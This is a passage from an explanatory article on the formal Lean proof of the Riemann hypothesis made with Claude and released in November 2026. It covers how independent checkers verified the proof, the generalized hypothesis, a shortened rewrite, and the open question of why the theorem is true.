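Mathematicians wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, for example, but they also hoped a proof would contain methods for other problems, as Bastounis and colleagues note. A commenter on Computational Complexity makes the same point about Perelman, whose techniques for proving the Poincaré conjecture have since had other uses. Nobody can reuse a technique buried in millions of lines of code until someone finds it. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the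 Riemann proof will take years.

Authors now have less reason to explain a proof before they announce it. Lance Fortnow, who co-runs the blog Computational Complexity, observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check had not finished. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture followed the written one by 16 years. When the formal proof comes first, the explanation may come late, or from someone other than the person who gets the credit.

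### Turning Lean back into prose

An AI model can translate a formal proof into ordinary language, but a literal translation is no easier to use. Torres reports that Alpöge said written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Whoever writes a useful account has to know which few steps matter and leave out the rest.

A translation back into prose can also be unfaithful, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, so someone has to check it against the code. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses such translations only to check theorem statements, not proofs. A model compares the Lean statement directly with the original, and a second check uses a translation of the Lean statement back into prose. Other tests look for numerical counterexamples and for theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. A failure in any of these blocks automatic acceptance. The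 paper's claim that back-translation "guarantees" an accurate statement is too strong, since two mistakes can cancel out. But that is much less likely than a single mistake, so the check is still worth making.

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* gives an overview instead of a full translation. It offers an interactive map of the mathematical fields that the proof draws on, next to maps of other proofs. It estimates how many fields each proof covers (a proof whose steps are spread evenly over four fields scores 4) and measures how often a step in one field depends on a step in another. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated everything. For the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result, the software assigned steps to fields based on the names of the Lean files. The map could help a reader decide which specialists to ask, but it doesn't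 explain why any step works.

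## All the checks in order: the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human had read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct the next day. The hypothesis was the best-known open problem in mathematics, so the checkers didn't need to search for an earlier proof and could start with the code.

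### The hypothesis in plain words

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For other values of s this sum does not approach a finite value, but there is exactly one way to extend the function smoothly to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros because they are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

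The zeros control how far the number of primes below x can differ from the usual estimate. If the hypothesis holds, the error is at most about √x, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, which is less than the square root of a million, 1,000. OpenAI's theorem of October 2026 had limited the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the Riemann hypothesis.

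### A proof without a paper

Alpöge published a four-page note and a 14-part Lean archive, which he had made with Anthropic's Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the archive, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) adds in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

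He did not publish a paper. The note gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later he called the figure a joke and said he had made the text long on purpose. Landymore puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. At one page an hour, a referee would still need 33 years of full-time work to read it.

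Torres points out that, without a paper, there was no written argument that could differ from the Lean one, the problem Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But the lack of a paper also meant people could judge the claim only by checking the code. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the day before, which gave outsiders another reason to run the checks themselves.

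### The first week

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, according to Quanta Magazine's account as Torres summarises it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a timed log, which supplies the first five entries here:

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
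|---|---|
| November 20, 16:43 | All 175,187 files had compiled without errors |
| November 20, about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel had rechecked every compiled file |
| November 20, 19:05 | nanoda accepted the exported proof |
| November 20, 21:19 | con-leche accepted the exported proof and confirmed the theorem statements |
| November 20, about 21:55 | lean4lean had accepted every compiled file |
| November 21, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |
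| November 25 | Anthropic employees posted a much shorter version |
| November 26 | The comparator and six kernels accepted the shorter version |

These checks needed large but not extraordinary computers. Nanoda took 28 minutes on a computer running 80 threads, or parallel streams of work. Con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads and needs about 50 GB of memory. The exported proof is 61.6 GB.

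Some programs failed to give a verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types, and a newer con-leche then accepted it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. No checker rejected anything, and these failures don't count against the proof because a checker that declines or runs out of steps has not found a false step.

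Sutherland ran his checks through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic proof. This is less of a concern because separate checking programs produced the verdicts, and Sutherland published the logs and the exported proof so that anyone could repeat the work.

Eight days before the release, Buzzard posted his four questions about AI-written Lean code on Xena. The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), uses them as its criteria and answers yes to the first three and no to the fourth.

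### Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?

Alpöge's main theorem proves a statement that was already in Mathlib. Here it is in Lean, one line at a time:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | The name "RiemannHypothesis" stands for the following statement |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
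| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not one of the trivial zeros, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

A careful reader can check where Lean's conventions might cause trouble. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the excluded numbers are −2, −4, −6 and so on, as they should be. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because Lean rounds down, but `s.re` is a real number, so `1 / 2` means one half.

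The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. Mathlib therefore gives `riemannZeta` an artificial value at 1. If that value were zero, a statement without this condition would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

The last thing to check is the definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so a reader who trusts those two theorems doesn't have to work through the definition.

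Experts had written and reviewed all this long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this part of Mathlib, including the statement of the hypothesis. A journal accepted the paper in June 2025, 17 months before Alpöge's release. So nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit his proof, and number theorists had plenty of time to find a mistake in it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, with its AI-written definitions, was much harder to check.

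A consequence of the theorem provides further evidence. Maier reports that Lean users combined the proof with existing code to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

1.781… · n · log(log n),

where the constant is e^γ, γ is Euler's constant and the logarithms are natural. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function or complex numbers, so its formal statement is easier to check. If a mistake had made Mathlib's version of the hypothesis too easy to prove, that version would almost certainly have been too weak to imply Robin's inequality.

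### Does the code compile?

Dozens of people had compiled the proof by the time the communities certified it. They all produced the same exported proof, so the result did not depend on one person's machine.

Sutherland also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files the proof uses were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. An altered copy of Mathlib could change the meaning of the theorem without changing its wording.

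In the first builds, the code could have interfered with the computer while it compiled. Maier reports that by November 22, a second build had succeeded in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. It produced the same exported proof as the original build.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean reports that the main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, so no part of its proof is unfinished. A text search of the files also found no `sorry`, no new axioms and no commands that bypass the kernel.

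Lean users wrote a short challenge file to rule out a disguised statement. The file imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two separately written tools, the comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the one in that file.

When the communities issued their certificate, the comparator had compared the statements and checked the axioms but had not finished its kernel runs, which use a single thread and are slow on a file of this size. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run to finish. According to Maier, it was still going on the morning of November 22, but by then a full comparator run had passed for Robin's inequality, whose proof includes Alpöge's proof.

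The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Sutherland and Maier report that in their own runs, the kernel had accepted every compiled file on the first evening, but its separate check of the export had not finished two days later. Other people may have completed that check sooner. The certificate did not depend on the kernel's check of the export, because several other checkers had already accepted the whole export.

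### Does the proof exploit a bug?

This question needed more care than usual because, as Maier notes, some of the code uses tactics that skip the checks Lean usually runs before a proof reaches the kernel. An honest author may do this to save time, and doing so is safe if the kernel is sound. But the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that summer had depended on bypassing those checks. The kernel was the only safeguard for parts of Alpöge's proof, so it was important to try other kernels.

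The communities ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof, a list of definitions, statements and proof terms that a checker reads but never runs. Hostile code in the original files therefore can't affect the verdict. The export also gives every checker the same input. Sutherland published the export's hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, so that people on different machines could confirm they were checking the same proof.

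By November 22, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron had all accepted the proof, as had Lean's own kernel when it rechecked the compiled files. A false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in each of these five programs, including con-leche and con-ron, whose method has itself been proved correct. Breitner had only just finished con-leche when the proof appeared. Anyone with doubts could try more programs, since his group's Lean Kernel Arena now lists 36 checkers.

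Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", as Maier reports.

### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's archive proves five theorems. The other four extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are like the zeta function except that each term of the sum has a weight. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example in which the weight depends on the remainder after division by 4. It is 1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers, so the function is

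1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

The zeta function is the case in which every weight is 1. Under the generalized hypothesis, the number of primes with each remainder also stays close to its estimate.

The communities certified only the original Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's archive supplies its own. Someone therefore had to ask Buzzard's first question again about that statement.

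In words, the formal statement is that every zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The word "strictly" is necessary because the statement would be false if it included zeros with real part 0. For example, if the weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the L-function equals (1 − 1/2^s) · ζ(s). At s = 0 the first factor is 1 − 1 = 0, so the L-function has a zero there.

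Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, provided this further check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where he published all five statements and explained why they express the two hypotheses. This was manageable because Loeffler and Stoll's project had already added Dirichlet L-functions to Mathlib, so only the statements were new. Rubinstein also compiled the archive on the university's servers, listed the axioms, and ran Lean's kernel and nanoda. By November 21, all five theorems had passed these checks.

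The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" sometimes refers to larger families of functions. Alpöge's theorems do not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions, so the hypotheses about those remain open.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the length of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000.

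Rubinstein checked the compact edition within a day. All 794 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the standard axioms. The comparator confirmed that the statements were the same as before, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran the comparator without its sandbox because his computers do not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with a sandbox.

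A complete comparator run had now confirmed the theorem, so confirmation no longer depended on finishing the slow kernel runs on the original 17-million-line version. The rewrite also makes it even less likely that the original exploited an obscure bug, since the exploit would have had to survive the removal of almost all the code. The rewrite isn't an independent proof, though, because Sernau's team started from Alpöge's proof.

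At 45 lines to a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,700 pages. One person working full-time at a page an hour could read it in about a year. The readable edition would take almost four years at that pace, but the reader might learn more from it.

### What nobody can explain yet

After the certification, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The kernel checks a routine calculation and a brilliant idea in the same way, so a successful check doesn't indicate where to look for an explanation.

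Mathematicians soon began to outline the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts. The first, which draws on many areas of number theory, puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. The second uses standard analysis to show that this limit rules out any zero with real part greater than 1/2. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Every nontrivial zero with real part less than 1/2 has a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, so there can't be any zeros of that kind either.

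Most of the difficulty is in the first part. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with help from three AI systems, and it reaches the same step. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, then reduces the limit to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow the end of the argument in ordinary mathematical language but must still rely on Lean for its central estimate.

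It is also unclear which ideas are new. According to Maier, Alpöge traces the argument to a method of Stepanov's, which proved a related hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov used polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Specialists will have to compare this idea with earlier work to judge how original it is. Rubinstein's draft helps by listing the published results that the Lean code uses.

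In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge's code is not yet a proof. They are right that mathematicians still lack most of what they had hoped to learn, but "empty" goes too far. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding any of Alpöge's code.

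The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also wants more than a correct theorem. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but says the path to "rigorous human understanding" is expected to be arduous. The institute wrote the prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it says their principles still apply, and these concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

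A solution must appear in a refereed journal or a similar publication at least two years before the institute can award the prize, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). Alpöge plans to write a proper account but had not published one by early December, so the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.
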